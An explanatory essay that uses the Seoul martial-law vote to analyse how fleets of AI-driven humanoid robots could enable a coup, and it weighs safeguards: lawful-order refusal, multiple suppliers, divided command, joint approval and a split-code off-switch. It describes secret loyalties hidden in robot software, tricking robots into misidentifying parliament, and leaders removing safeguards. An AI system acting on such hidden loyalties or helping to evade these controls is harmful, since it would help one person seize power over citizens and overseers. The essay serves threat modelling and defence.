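The vote needed 151 of the Assembly's 300 members, so the soldiers could have prevented it by removing 40 of the 190. If it takes four robots to carry out one struggling person, 160 robots could have removed all 40, and the whole episode was short enough for a single battery charge. The robots would have had to get through a crowd and past the barricades, which no maker has yet shown a humanoid doing. But robots under the president's control would not have waited 40 minutes for an explanation or disobeyed his orders at the door.

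Soldiers' refusal is still an unreliable protection against coups. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and in each one enough soldiers went along. Few of Wagner's fighters are known to have refused to march on Moscow, and the East India Company's officers used their power to disobey for their own benefit. Robots that reliably followed civilian law could even make coups rarer in countries where officers often seize power, so the danger comes from robots that follow a person instead.

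### Objections and replies

Civilian robots have no armour, weapons or military training, which is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could seize a country with a captured fleet in the next few years. Forethought argues, however, that what a robot can do matters more than what its maker intended, and recommends similar safeguards for any group of general-purpose robots that someone could quickly repurpose for a coup. A humanoid with good enough hands could use the rifles that police and soldiers already have, so the plotter would not need a special factory. LeBlanc says he wants the Phantom to be able to use any weapon a person can.

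A plotter with 2,700 robots in the capital would also have to face the police and most of the army, and human soldiers might be quicker to fire on robots than on their comrades. The best counterargument comes from Singh's account. These forces must first decide to fight, and each commander will wait to see what the others do. This counterargument is weaker if the army knows in advance who should give the order to resist. A government could easily arrange this by naming several officers in different cities who are authorized to act if they lose contact with the capital.

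One objection is that a robot force would take years to build and people would notice. This objection is much stronger against a company that secretly builds combat robots than against one that sells useful machines to everybody. People can watch a fleet grow for years without alarm if it works in warehouses and hospitals, because they wouldn't see a secret loyalty in its software. Forethought accepts that raising a private army is slow and visible today, and expects this to change only if AI greatly speeds up both design and manufacturing.

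The last objection is that robots also need people to repair them, and those people could refuse, as soldiers can. With 90,000 working robots and a 2% daily failure rate, 1,800 would break down each day. If each repair took a technician four hours, 900 technicians would have to work eight hours a day to keep up.

However, 900 is only a hundredth of 90,000, and a plotter would find it much easier to bribe or threaten 900 people than to win over an army. The technicians' refusal would also come too late to prevent the seizure, and would matter more to whether the plotter could stay in power. Forethought expects AI eventually to do the repairs too, which would remove this check. But automated repairs and factories that run without people both depend on the same disputed forecasts.

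Together, these objections make a coup with present humanoids very unlikely, but they are much weaker for a future army that has bought thousands of autonomous robots and put them under a single chain of command.

### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

Forethought recommends training military AI to follow the law and refuse orders to break it. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, and the robots would not fear a court martial. But people often disagree about what is lawful during a crisis. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's martial law, while a robot outside the National Assembly would have had minutes to decide whether to obey its orders.

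One answer would be to train robots to predict how a court would rule. But Forethought points out that if thousands of armed robots deferred to a court, its judges could stage a coup themselves. The law can also contain loopholes that nobody has noticed, and a ruler with good AI advice would look for them.

Simple prohibitions would be more dependable than general legal judgement. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an uprising. That would prevent a massacre by robots, but it would not have protected the lawmakers in Seoul, because robots could have carried them out of the building without firing. A rule that no robot may enter parliament or detain its members would have covered that case. It would also have been easy to justify, since South Korea's constitution gives the president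 no special powers over parliament even under martial law.

Such a rule, like limits on speed and force, would have to be stored where ordinary updates cannot remove it. A hacker might still get a robot to mistake the parliament for a warehouse, so the army should have several independent groups try to trick the robots before it deploys them.

Armed forces usually promise to keep a person in control. Foundation says it supports military use only if a human makes the final decision to use force, РБК-Украина reports. But its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, has said that its robots will need to make fully autonomous decisions in some urgent situations, according to Zambian Observer. Even when the promise is kept, it matters how many people share the decisions, because if one loyal officer approves the actions of 1,000 robots, almost nobody is in a position to refuse orders.

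### Several suppliers

Buying robots from several makers protects an army less than it seems to if a few battalions are enough for a coup. With three equal suppliers, a disloyal one would still control 900 of the 2,700 robots in the example capital. The other 1,800 help only if somebody quickly orders them to resist.

Rulers have long used a similar method with human forces, setting up presidential guards or armed police to balance the army. Erica De Bruin, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), found that such counterweights make coups less likely to succeed. She also found that creating a new one can provoke a coup attempt by officers who feel threatened, and that any fighting that follows is more likely to grow into a civil war. A robot force under separate command could carry the same risks.

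Forethought stresses that the suppliers also need AI from different developers. Such independence can already be hard to find in the American market. According to IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*, Foundation bought Boardwalk Robotics in 2024 and based its Phantom MK-1 on Boardwalk's humanoid, Alex. IHMC was Boardwalk's research partner, and the IHMC robot that won the Army's competition is also called Alex. An army that bought from both Foundation and IHMC might get two versions of much the same design.

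Buyers should also look at how each supplier is run. Pathak owns most of Foundation's shares and is its only director, so no board could dismiss him for misusing a fleet.

### Divided command and an off-switch

Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military robots to stage a coup. To ensure this, an army could put each small group of robots under a different officer, as it does with soldiers, or require several people to approve any order to a large group.

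Suppose 27 officers each command 100 of the 2,700 robots in the capital, and each has a 70% chance of obeying an improper order from the president. On average, about 19 officers would obey, giving him about 1,900 robots, which may be enough for a coup. If the chance of obeying is only 20%, he gets about 540. In practice, the officers would watch one another, as in Singh's account, and the last ten would find it much harder to refuse if the first ten had obeyed.

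Joint approval avoids this because any one approver can block an order. But it is slower, and an enemy could paralyse the robots by killing or cutting off one of the approvers. An army could limit these problems by requiring joint approval only for operations inside the country. Officers could command their own robots abroad, where speed matters more and a coup is hardly possible. The robots would then need a reliable way to detect which country they are in.

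The last safeguard Forethought suggests for these weapons is a remote off-switch. It should be hard-coded and under human control, so that it works even if someone has tampered with the AI. It offers no protection against a head of state who is the only person able to use it, so the speaker of parliament and a senior judge could each hold half of the code. The switch could also be limited to robots on home territory, so that an enemy who stole the code could not disable an army fighting abroad. The Seoul vote came two and a half hours after the declaration of martial law, so the two officials would need to reach each other and act within minutes.

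A determined president could order the army to remove the switch before attempting a coup. Forethought accepts that leaders may be able to remove many safeguards, but expects that some would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Removing the switch from thousands of robots would also take time and require engineers' help, and any of those engineers could refuse or warn the parliament.
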